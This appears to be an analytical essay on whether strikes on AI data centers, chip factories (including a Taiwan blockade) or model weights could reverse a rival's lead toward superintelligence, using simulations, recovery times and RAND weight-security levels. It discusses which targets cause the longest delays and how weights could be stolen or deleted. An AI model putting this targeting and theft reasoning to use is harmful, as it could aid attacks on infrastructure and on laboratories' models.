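American history suggests that the government can step in when private insurers won't cover an attack, but not always quickly. Within a week of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the federal government created a public corporation to insure private property against war damage, and the corporation was selling policies by the following summer. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, commercial insurers began to exclude terrorism, and Congress took until November 2002 to pass a law under which the government shares the losses. Supporters of that law blamed the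 lack of insurance for stalled building projects. A similar 14-month gap in coverage after a strike on AI data centers would do more lasting damage than the loss of 90 percent of the chips.

The largest cloud companies earn enough from other businesses to keep building for some time without outside lenders, which puts them in a better position than most borrowers. An AI laboratory that rents its compute and relies on investors to cover its losses could not do the same. If the strike also took its product offline, the laboratory would lose revenue just when it needed to pay for more capacity, and its growth would start to depend on the computing power that survived.

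After a single strike on the United States, the most realistic assumption is probably that construction would return to its old schedule after an interruption of some months. The interruption would be shorter if the government treated AI as essential to the war and agreed to cover losses. In a small country that hosts foreign companies' chips, construction may never return to its old schedule. Nobody has tested any of this on a major AI power, so any estimate of the interruption's length is a judgment about politics and finance as much as engineering.

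### From lost chips to lost time

A lag in compute doesn't translate directly into an equal delay in capability (D), because the surviving chips continue to do research. A laboratory that loses 90 percent of its compute probably loses less than 90 percent of its speed, because it drops the least useful experiments first. Forethought reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate) about five times faster.

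If the same ratio applies in reverse, losing 90 percent of the compute would make research five times slower. Each chip lost would slow research more than the one before, so losing half the compute would cut research speed by only 38 percent, while losing 99 percent would make research 25 times slower.

This estimate can replace the cruder assumption in the earlier examples that progress is proportional to compute. Suppose the attacker, which is 20 months from the capability, destroys 90 percent of the compute of the rival that is 12 months from it, without any loss to itself. The rival's 12 months include its planned growth, with compute doubling every seven months. Suppose also that research speed depends only on compute, according to the fivefold ratio.

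| What happens to construction | Rival arrives (months) | Delay D (months) | First (attacker arrives at 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues on the old schedule | 15.3 | 3.3 | Rival |
| Stops for 6 months, then resumes | 20.8 | 8.8 | Attacker, narrowly |
| Stops for 12 months, then resumes | 26.3 | 14.3 | Attacker |
| Growth depends on the surviving stock | 29.1 | 17.1 | Attacker |
| Stops for good | 93.5 | 81.5 | Attacker |

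If a great power lost nine-tenths of its AI compute but kept to its old construction schedule, it would still finish ahead of the attacker. The same damage with a half-year interruption to construction would be just enough to reverse the lead. The attacker can count the buildings it hits but has to guess how bankers, insurers and the rival's legislature will react, so it could be badly wrong in expecting the schedule to collapse.

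### A simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute

A 2026 simulation examines the same problem in much more detail. It was built to estimate how long attacks on compute could keep the United States or China from training a model of a given size. Earlier arguments about MAIM were mostly about whether states would dare to attack, whereas the simulation starts with what a successful attack would achieve.

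The simulation measures a model's size in effective compute. If a better algorithm halves the number of operations needed for the same result, effective compute doubles with the same chips. The simulation sets effective compute thresholds for two kinds of AI defined by the AI Futures Project: a superhuman AI researcher and artificial superintelligence (ASI). A delay is the extra time the defender takes to reach one of these thresholds.

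The simulation's projection of physical compute comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The simulation divides the world total between countries and sites using Epoch's data. For China, it starts from an outside estimate of about 14 percent of the world's compute and lowers this to 9 percent by the date of the strike, because it assumes the United States will have closed off some imports, smuggling and foreign rentals. A model of software progress, also from the AI Futures Project, then estimates how quickly algorithms improve with that compute. More compute allows more experiments and more AI researchers, so removing chips slows software progress too.

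To simulate a strike, the author removes part of the compute, reruns the model and compares the result with the undisturbed path. The runs differ in what share of national compute the attacker destroys, whether it also hits the chip supply chain, whether the attacks continue, and whether the defender gathers its surviving compute in one project. The author groups the attacks into minimal, medium and maximal strikes.

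| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centers | 50 to 90% of installed compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, on the supply chain | The leading chip and packaging plants | A peak delay nearly ten times as long if the attack comes early, and much less if it comes late |
| Medium | Data centers and supply chain together, once | A similar peak, but later attacks remain effective |
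| Maximal | The same, then 90% of new compute every month | By far the most effective |

Under the first formula, a one-time strike on data centers does little because each year adds more compute than the last, so even a 90 percent loss soon becomes small compared with what has been added since. An attack on the supply chain instead reduces these additions, which would have provided most future compute. This kind of attack is less effective late in the contest because the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs to finish.

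In a medium strike, destroying installed chips and damaging factories reinforce each other, because the defender needs new chips to recover and the damaged factories can't supply them. A maximal strike keeps most of the planned chips from leaving a factory and destroys most of the rest after installation. It is much more effective than the other strikes because the last few percent of compute the defender has left contribute the most to research.

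Even so, no simulated strike in the last year before ASI causes a delay of more than three years. The author suggests thinking of strikes on compute as a delay of roughly one to five years across all the scenarios, and concludes that such strikes can delay ASI but cannot prevent a state that is determined to continue from reaching it.

That conclusion is sound for denial but has much less bearing on reversal. A three-year delay would overturn any lead that analysts currently attribute to the United States, as long as the attacker didn't suffer a similar delay. But only the wide attacks cause delays close to that long. An attack on a few large data centers, the kind a government could most easily present as limited, would barely delay the rival. The author expects a multi-year delay to require hitting several dozen targets, some more than once. This would be particularly difficult for China,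 because it has the harder military task and its own AI industry uses chips from the supply chain it would be attacking. In the terms of the test, a strike large enough to give a high D would also give China a high S.

The simulation's number of targets may even be too low. It assumes that compute will keep concentrating in very large sites, until a few dozen hold most of a country's total. But by Epoch's central estimate, the 99 sites it tracked in late 2026 held only 46 percent of the world's AI compute. If all of them were American and the United States had 75 percent of the world total, destroying every one would remove about 60 percent of American compute. Reaching 90 percent would also require finding and hitting many smaller data centers. Compute might be concentrated enough by the date of the strike for the simulation's number to be right.

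### Moving the surviving compute to one project

Besides building new chips, the defender can change how it uses the surviving ones. In the simulation's main defensive response, the government takes 90 percent of the country's compute, both what survives and what is built afterwards, and gives it to the leading AI company. The company uses all of it for research and development and stops serving customers, which the author assumes had taken 37 percent of its compute.

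When the government does this in the same month as a medium strike, it nearly cancels the delay, even though the strike destroys most of the country's chips. This is possible because the largest owners have far more computing power than any one AI laboratory uses for research. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners had about 14 million H100-equivalents between them. OpenAI, the largest user among the AI laboratories, had about 1.7 million. If 37 percent of that served customers, about 1.1 million was left for research.

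If an attacker destroyed 90 percent of the 14 million, about 1.4 million would survive. If the government then gave 90 percent of those, or nearly 1.3 million, to OpenAI for research alone, the company would have slightly more research compute than it had before the strike. The attacker would have to destroy about 92 percent of the country's compute to leave the leading laboratory worse off the next day.

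The advantage of reassigning compute to research doesn't last if the strike has also stopped the supply of chips. Without the attack, the laboratory's research compute would have doubled to 2.1 million after seven months and reached 4.3 million after fourteen. If the 1.3 million it has after reassignment barely grew, by month fourteen the laboratory would have less than a third of the research compute it had planned. Reassignment helps most when the project is close to finishing, which is also when a frightened rival is most likely to attack.

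An attack on the supply chain alone could speed the rival up. All 14 million chips survive in that case, and the government gives the laboratory almost 13 million, about 12 times its research compute before the attack. Without the attack, the laboratory would have needed more than two years to get that many. The simulation's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens Washington into nationalizing compute. D would be negative because the strike would give the rival's leading project more chips than it would have had in peace.

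All of this optimistically assumes that the government acts at once and that almost everything it takes is useful. Some American compute is in other countries, whose governments may object. Google designs its own chips, so a laboratory whose software runs on Nvidia's would have to adapt that software to use Google's well. Many of the surviving sites would be too small or too poorly connected for a large training run, though they could still run experiments or copies of AI systems that do research. The laboratory would also need an intact copy of its model and code stored elsewhere.

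The government would also face political opposition to reassigning chips, because banks, hospitals and other businesses use them and the military may want them for models already in service. The Defense Production Act lets a president put national defense orders ahead of others, but companies could dispute its scope. If laboratories lost their paying customers, the government would also have to replace the revenue that helped pay for new data centers. If the reassignment took six months instead of one, the leading project would be short of compute for most of that time.

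The near-cancellation also depends on how the defender was using its compute before the attack. In the example, the country had a large reserve because the leading laboratory controlled only about an eighth of its compute. A government that believes superintelligence is a year away has a strong reason to use that reserve immediately. It would then start with nearly 13 million chips in one project, and losing 90 percent of them would leave 1.3 million. The project would suffer a tenfold loss, compared with almost no loss in the example, even though the same number of chips survived.

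China may commit its spare chips to the race before any attack. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects Beijing to pool its scarce chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. That would be a sensible way to catch up, but it would leave fewer chips elsewhere to replace any that are destroyed. The United States spreads its compute across several rival companies and millions of customers, so it uses that compute less efficiently in the race but has more available to replace losses.

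### Whether the assumptions hold

The simulation assumes that the defender keeps racing during the attack and spends whatever it takes to keep the original building schedule. Its author acknowledges that investors and insurers might withdraw, and leaves open whether the government would replace them. The three-year limit therefore applies to a rich and determined defender. A country whose construction stopped for a year could be delayed by much more, as the earlier table suggests. But a government that put its economy on a war footing might build faster than private companies had planned, which would shorten the delay.

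The growth rate is also uncertain. Dean's original forecast for *AI 2027* had the world's AI compute growing about 2.25 times a year, which means doubling every ten months. Epoch's figure is seven months, so if the simulation uses Dean's rate, the effects of its strikes last too long. After a 90 percent loss and ten months of production on the old schedule, the lag is about nine months if compute doubles every ten months, but about four if it doubles every seven.

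Software progress makes a bigger difference. In the earlier table, the rival that never gets another chip takes almost seven extra years. The simulation's maximal strike is nearly as severe, but if it comes in the last year before ASI, it causes a delay of at most three years. Accelerating software progress can explain a gap of that size. As AI takes over more of the research, it finds better algorithms faster, so each surviving chip can do more. The rival can then reach the threshold with hardware that would have been far too little a year earlier.

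Nobody has seen software progress accelerate that far without a matching increase in compute. New algorithms need testing, and the most important tests may need large clusters. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that a compute shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If so, the three-year limit is too low, and destroying chips late in the contest would do more damage than in the simulation. Forethought's fivefold ratio and the simulation's software model both come from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

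The third restriction is that the attacker hits only compute and the factories that supply it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says MAIM's supporters also expect hacking and attacks on energy infrastructure. The still broader model in *AI Sovereignty*, by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, has two countries that each try to build up their own compute, power, water, data and workforce and can degrade the other's. The paper also discusses interference through space, hacking and supply chains. An attacker could use these to prolong the interruption, for example by delaying equipment deliveries while the rival rebuilds. The model is qualitative, so it gives no estimate of how many months any of this would add.

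Forethought considers what would happen if both sides lost their compute under Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China pause software progress but keep building data centers, each placing them where the other can destroy them in response to cheating. Forethought objects that a cheater could send its model weights and new algorithms elsewhere just before the attack and start rebuilding with a head start. The other side would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories, and eventually its robot-run industry, or the cheater would soon replace the lost compute.

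Under the same plan, countries would keep some chips in storage, out of each other's reach, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. The United States would hold 80 percent of the stored chips and China 8 percent. Forethought calculates that mutual destruction in 2040 would reduce Chinese compute from about half of American compute to a tenth. China could therefore carry out a perfectly successful strike and end up much further behind, because the United States would have more chips in storage.

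## Chip factories as an alternative target

A country that keeps receiving new chips soon replaces the ones it has lost, so an attacker might strike chip factories instead of data centers. Only a few factories can make the leading AI chips, but they also make chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers worldwide, including in the attacker's own country.

### Losing deliveries instead of installed chips

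Suppose again that a country has 100 units of compute and its stock doubles every seven months. If an attacker cuts off 90 percent of its new chips and leaves the installed ones running, the country still has 100 units the next day. After seven months it has 110 units instead of 200, and after fourteen months 130 instead of 400. If c is the fraction of deliveries lost, the lag is

L = t − T·log2(1 + (1 − c)(2^(t/T) − 1)).

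| Months since the attack | Lag after losing 90% of installed chips once | Lag after losing 90% of new chips from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 months | 0 |
| 7 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 14 | 2.6 months | 11 months |
| 21 | 1.2 months | 16 months |

The damage from lost deliveries starts at zero and exceeds the damage from destroyed chips after seven months. But the harm to a rival depends on how many more chips it needs. The next table assumes, as before, that ten times as much compute makes research five times faster. It also assumes that deliveries never recover, so the delays it lists are upper limits. The 62 and 90 percent columns use a low and a high estimate of what the world would lose without Taiwan.

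| Rival's distance from the capability | Delay if it loses 62% of new chips | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 months | 14 months | 38 months |
| 12 months | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.7 months |
| 6 months | 0.7 months | 1.2 months | 1.4 months |
| 3 months | 0.2 months | 0.3 months | 0.3 months |

A rival that is three months from finishing already has nearly all the chips it will use, so an attack on chip factories would hardly affect it. The simulated attacks showed the same pattern. An attacker that waits for proof that the rival's project is dangerous will probably have waited too long for such an attack to work.

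If the rival is 12 months from the capability and the attacker is 20 months from it, the rival would finish in month 19 even if it never received another chip, about a month before the attacker. If they were 24 and 32 months away, losing 90 percent of new chips would delay the rival until month 38, and the attacker would finish first. Losing 62 percent would delay the rival only until month 30, so it would still finish before the attacker.

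All of this assumes the attacker's own deliveries continue. If both countries lost all their new chips in the first example, the loss would delay the rival by 7 months and the attacker by 23. The country further from the capability is delayed longer because it was relying on more chips that haven't been made yet.

### How an AI chip is made

American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips. A foundry, which is a factory that makes chips for other companies, then prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells. A packaging plant then mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. A shortage at any step delays the finished product.

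TSMC had 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent. The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is almost as concentrated. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts the combined share of two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, at 83 percent.

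| Step | Main suppliers | Where | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google | Mostly the United States | Several, and the designs are files that companies can copy |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | None on the market |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan, some in Arizona | Samsung and Intel, after redesign and at smaller scale |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan | Intel and specialist packaging firms, still expanding |
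| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Mostly South Korea | The other two, but only with spare capacity |

ASML is the hardest supplier to replace, but losing it would take effect slowly because the machines it has already sold would keep working while spare parts lasted. Losing the foundries would have a much quicker effect. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a customer who changes foundries needs about five years to learn the new technology, make test chips and reach high volume. Wei has an interest in saying so, but his claim is supported by the fact that customers have stayed with TSMC through a severe shortage. Packaging may be easier to move. Wei admitted that TSMC's packaging capacity was tight enough to limit its customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival technology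 that could meet some of the demand.

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chip supply differ. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts the island's share of the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 62 percent, based on production capacity in 2024. Semafor reports that TSMC makes over 90 percent of the most advanced chips. The lower figure probably includes capacity that Intel and Samsung use for their own products, which an AI company couldn't easily take over. The higher figure is closer for AI, since Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* reports that TSMC makes nearly all of America's AI compute in Taiwan. In the example with the rival 24 months away, the choice of figure changes who finishes first.

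### Recovery from earthquakes, fires and power failures

Chip factories break down easily and usually recover within months. A wafer spends about three months going through hundreds of steps in very clean air, so even a brief power outage can ruin thousands of unfinished wafers and force engineers to recalibrate the machines. The times below come from the companies' own announcements.

| Interruption | Recovery |
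|---|---|
| Kioxia, Japan, 2019: 13-minute power failure | About one month to normal production |
| Samsung, Texas, 2021: shutdown in a winter storm | About six weeks |
| TSMC, Taiwan, 2024: magnitude 7 earthquake | Over 70% of machines running within ten hours |
| Renesas, Japan, 2021: fire that damaged 23 machines | About three months to full production |
| Renesas, Japan, 2011: magnitude 9 earthquake | Nearly three months to restart, over six to full supply |

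In every case the building was standing and the company still had its staff and most of its machines. Suppliers and customers also helped. Renesas got thousands of outside workers in 2011, many from carmakers that needed its chips. During a war, engineers might be in the army or unwilling to go to work, and foreign technicians would probably have left.

A 2020 fire at an Asahi Kasei Microdevices factory in Japan is a better guide to severe damage. It burned for days, and the company turned to other manufacturers, including Renesas, to make its chips. They could do so because the chips used older technology. Nobody has enough spare capacity to do the same for TSMC's newest processes.

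### Building a new factory

TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started commercial production there in late 2024, a little under four years later. In April 2026 the company said in its earnings call (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) that it had finished constructing the second one, but that volume production would begin only in the second half of 2027. Engineers spend that interval of more than a year installing the machines and reducing the number of defects. A second factory in Japan is due to make similar chips in 2028.

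Wei estimates that a new generation of chips takes five to seven years, including the time to invent the technology. A company rebuilding a destroyed factory would already know the process, so three to four years is a more reasonable estimate in peacetime, and possibly less in an emergency. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC now builds or converts nine factory phases a year, up from about four. TSMC also converts machines from one generation of chips to the next, which is quicker than starting from scratch.

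These options help most when one factory is lost. If several were lost at once, their owners would all need EUV machines from the same supplier, and many of the engineers who know how to run them might be dead or trapped in Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The first seems too optimistic if the new capacity has to be built, given how long Arizona took. The second would be right only if the rest of the industry failed to rebuild even with enormous amounts of money.

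The factories already planned outside Taiwan will gradually reduce the damage. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, and TrendForce reports that the site should eventually have ten chip factories and two packaging plants. TrendForce also reports that defect rates there now match Taiwan's, and that Arizona will have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips once the announced projects are complete. TSMC won't give a firm schedule for the latest expansion. It is also building 13 more factories in Taiwan, where it starts production of each new generation to keep the factories close to its researchers. As of 2026, Arizona still had no advanced packaging plant, so some of its wafers could become useless for AI if Taiwan were cut off.

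### A blockade or war over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has practiced blockading it. A blockade could stop chip production without damaging any factory, because Taiwan imports its fuel and the chemicals and gases that chipmaking requires. When war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, TSMC told investors in mid-April that the Taiwanese government had secured enough liquefied natural gas to last through at least May. The government was looking for more, but during a blockade, the ships carrying it would have to get through.

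Bloomberg Economics expects the world's chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade. If the factories had been idle, exports could take months to resume after the blockade ended. The United States could therefore lose half a year of deliveries or more from a three-month blockade. Bloomberg's figures assume a year-long blockade to make comparison easier, although its analysts think other countries would break it or China would lift it much sooner. A war could damage the factories themselves and extend the disruption from months to years.

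| Change in GDP in the first year (Bloomberg Economics) | Blockade | US-China war |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −12.5% | −40% (assumed) |
| South Korea | n/a | −23% |
| Japan | n/a | −14.7% |
| China | −8.9% | −11% |
| European Union | n/a | −10.9% |
| India | n/a | −8% |
| United States | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| World | −5.3% | −9.6% |

Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. The Institute for Economics and Peace, on its site Vision of Humanity, estimates that a blockade would reduce world output by only 2.8 percent but Taiwan's by nearly 40 percent, three times Bloomberg's figure for Taiwan. Their estimates for China are closer, at about 7 percent from the institute and 9 percent from Bloomberg.

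Taiwan would suffer the largest economic loss, but the United States would lose the most AI chips. Stockpiles would help little. TSMC had 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, but much of it was presumably in Taiwan, where a blockade would trap it. The chips already running in American data centers would protect the United States much more. If nobody received new chips, the five largest American owners would keep an advantage of about 14 to 1 over Chinese companies until the existing chips wore out.

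China would overtake the United States only if its own supply kept growing. If American chip deliveries stopped completely, China's stock would still have to double almost four times to catch up. That would take 27 months at the recent global growth rate, or nearly four years if the stock doubled annually.

China probably could not keep up either rate without Taiwan. Most of the foreign chips it buys or smuggles come from the same factories. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people that month with smuggling servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to China. SMIC can make AI processors, but it gets fewer usable chips because it lacks EUV machines. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has 10 percent of the market for ordinary DRAM, the standard memory in computers, but doesn't appear in Counterpoint's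 HBM table.

This dependence may not last. SMIC's sales rose 20 percent in a single quarter of 2026, and CXMT's share of DRAM more than doubled in a year. If China could make its own AI chips in large numbers while America was still two years from the capability, cutting off Taiwan might put China ahead. The threat would fade as production outside Taiwan grew or the American project neared completion. Capturing the factories would be less useful to China than it sounds, because they need foreign parts, software and technicians. Bloomberg Economics thinks Washington might also extend its export controls to the island.

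### The cost to everyone else

Even if a blockade worked, it would affect much more than American AI. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that high-performance computing, a category that includes AI, made up 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Almost a third came from other products, with phones alone at 21 percent. Sabotage that hit one factory and killed nobody would have the same problem, because all of that factory's customers would lose their chips.

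Countries with no part in the contest would suffer too. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, based on research in 2022, estimates that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of annual economic activity at risk, before any sanctions or fighting. It names the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Singapore, which assemble and test products containing Taiwanese chips. Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Laos have relied on China to refinance its loans to them, and China could stop doing so in a financial crisis. These governments could do little about the cause, but China would have to deal with their anger. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that Beijing still cares about its reputation in poorer countries and that European diplomats should use this to discourage an attack.

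These costs make it unlikely that China would blockade Taiwan just to gain time in AI. China could still blockade it for other reasons, since it wanted the island long before AI chips mattered, and a war over Taiwan could change the AI contest as a side effect.

The United States can limit China's future chip supply much more narrowly by refusing to sell it advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and HBM, and by pressing the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to do the same. Export controls leak and encourage China to build its own supply chain, but they don't require Washington to attack a nuclear power or cut off its own chip supply.

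## Destroying, stealing or corrupting model weights

An attacker who can't cut off a rival's chips might target the models already trained on them. A laboratory can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the final training runs of its leading models. The result is a set of files, which, unlike a chip factory, can exist in many places at once.

### Why deletion is hard to make final

A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Either fits on a portable drive. An ordinary hard drive can copy two terabytes in less than three hours at 200 megabytes per second.

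To resume an interrupted training run, a laboratory needs a checkpoint, a larger file that contains both the weights and the running averages the training algorithm uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. With common settings, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for this model, which still fits on one large hard drive. If the staff saved a checkpoint every week and kept the drive disconnected from any network, an attacker who deleted everything else would set training back by about a week.

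An attacker who wants to destroy a model permanently has to eliminate every copy, and a popular model already runs at many sites. Those copies may share a weakness, because one administrator's account or one piece of software may control them all. Customers of Yandex and Amazon Web Services lost data in the attacks of 2026, and a backup in the same building gives little protection against a missile. A disconnected drive in another city avoids both problems, and an attacker would struggle to find out whether one exists.

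### Every backup is another copy to steal

However, each backup also gives thieves another copy to steal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each copy has a 50 percent chance of being destroyed in an attack and a 2 percent chance of being stolen, independently of the others. With n copies, the chance of losing them all is 0.5^n, and the chance that a thief gets at least one is 1 − 0.98^n.

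| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 25% | 4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18.3% |

Keeping five copies of the weights makes total loss unlikely but raises the risk of theft almost fivefold. Each copy beyond the fifth adds nearly two percentage points to the risk of theft and barely reduces the risk of total loss.

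*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, defines the usual scale for weight security. The scale has five levels, SL1 to SL5. A laboratory at SL1 can keep out amateurs, and one at SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 is meant to stop most routine operations by the leading state hackers. SL5 is meant to stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

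RAND recommends keeping few copies of the weights, in central locations, because a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy. At SL3, no more than 20 people can copy the weights. Limiting output also makes large files slow to steal. In one of RAND's examples, a researcher can take one gigabyte of output a month from the machines that hold the weights. At that rate, removing a terabyte would take 83 years. A compressed or partial copy may work nearly as well, so RAND advises laboratories to plan as if the useful part were at most a tenth of the file, but removing a tenth would still take eight years. Limiting output doesn't prevent deletion, which doesn't require moving any data.

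RAND's study does not cover deletion or tampering, and its SL5 measures put secrecy well ahead of keeping the model available. One measure forbids any alternative way to recover an encryption key. This closes off a route for thieves, but it also means that losing the key has the same effect for the owner as erasing the weights.

A later draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy. Its goal is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, a level designed to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft places the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Each enclave must be in a single facility. A laboratory may have several, but it can't link them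 directly by network, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

Sending drives by courier works for backups but would seriously hinder training one model at several sites. Even in the earlier example of training with infrequent communication, the sites exchanged results every 83 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest a daily exchange on physical media for one type of training, but they acknowledge that their rules may make training across distant sites infeasible. A laboratory that follows the draft would therefore be better protected from theft but might have to train its model in one place, where a missile could stop the work.

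Encryption eases the tradeoff between backing up weights and keeping them secret. A laboratory can store encrypted copies in many places and guard the much smaller key separately. It can also split the key into five parts, any three of which can restore it. The laboratory could then recover the key after losing two parts, and a thief would need to steal three.

Laboratories are probably some way behind these standards. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, as part of a standard that it did not claim would stop the most capable states. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that laboratories sometimes still store weights on researchers' laptops, which RAND rules out even at SL2. A copy on a forgotten laptop could let a laboratory recover its weights after losing every other copy, but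 it would also be easy to steal.

### Retraining after a total loss

Even if the attacker destroys every copy of the weights, the laboratory still has its chips, data, code and staff, and it can retrain the model without repeating most of the experiments that led to it. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only 9.6 percent, roughly $500 million, went to the final training runs of the models it released. The share was 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax, though the estimates for all three companies have wide margins of error.

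Spending on a run is a reasonable guide to how long it occupies the chips. If OpenAI had used all its research chips only to repeat a year's final runs, it could in principle have finished in about five weeks, and MiniMax in about 12. Real retraining would be slower, because some stages have to wait for others and adding chips doesn't speed up a run proportionally.

A more cautious estimate of retraining time starts from the length of the original run. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile because a laboratory that started later could use better chips and methods. Nine months is therefore a sensible upper limit for repeating a single run on the same number of chips. The repeat could take less time, because the laboratory would know which mistakes to avoid and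 would usually have more chips, as the stock of compute has recently doubled every seven months.

| What the attacker destroys | What the owner does | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| The copies at one site | Loads another copy | Hours or days |
| All copies except a month-old offline checkpoint | Restores it and repeats the lost training | Up to a month |
| Every copy, but no chips | Trains again from the start | Weeks to nine months |
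| Every copy and 90% of the chips | Trains again on the remaining chips | A year or more, unless new chips arrive |

If the rival in the standard example needed three months to retrain and did nothing else meanwhile, it would arrive in month 15, still five months ahead of the attacker. The attacker would win only in the extreme case of nine months' retraining, and then by one month. Deletion is much more dangerous when combined with a strike on compute. Work that would have taken OpenAI five weeks with all its research chips would take about 50 weeks with a tenth of them, though one good backup would save the laboratory most of that time.

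Even three months probably overstates the loss, since a leading model is soon out of date. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, for about a year after March 2023, and no later model has stayed there for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. By the time the laboratory had recreated its best model, another model would usually have passed it, so the laboratory would do better to train the successor it was already planning.

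The seven-week figure applies to individual models, not to countries. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range four to 14), according to Epoch AI. Losing one American model would therefore do little to reduce the US lead if other American companies kept theirs.

The loss would be worse if AI did most of the laboratory's research, because the laboratory would lose its workforce as well as its product, and so its fastest way of making a replacement. A rival close to fully automated research has the most to lose from deletion, but it also has strong reason to keep backup copies, which take only a few thousand dollars' worth of drives.

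### What a thief gains

Theft differs from destruction because the owner still has the model. In the test for reversing a lead (R + D > A + S), theft reduces A, the time the attacker still needs, whereas destruction increases D, the rival's delay.

In the standard example, a country that steals its rival's best model can at most erase its eight-month deficit, which would leave both countries 12 months from the capability. But theft could make a much smaller strike decisive. Once the two are level, a strike that delays the rival by two months would put the attacker first, provided it delays the attacker by less than two months. Without the theft, the strike would have to delay the rival by more than eight months, even if it didn't delay the attacker at all.

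A state that catches up by stealing weights also needs enough compute to keep up. RAND estimated in 2024 that the compute to run a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. That is cheap for a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack, and RAND was mainly concerned with misuse. But a state that wants to overtake the owner has to run thousands of copies, conduct experiments and train the next model. Suppose the leading American project had 14 times as much compute as the leading Chinese one, the same ratio as between the largest American chip owners and all Chinese companies. If ten times the compute makes research five times faster, the Chinese project would work about six times more slowly from the same starting point, and would soon need to steal again to keep up.

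A country that steals an AI already able to do research without human help reaches the threshold itself, only slightly later than the owner. It would still have fewer copies running, and it might not understand the methods behind the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes those methods as harder to isolate than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories.

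Theft is also harder to undo than destruction, because an owner can retrain a deleted model but can't recall a copied file. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model and one from the French company Mistral.

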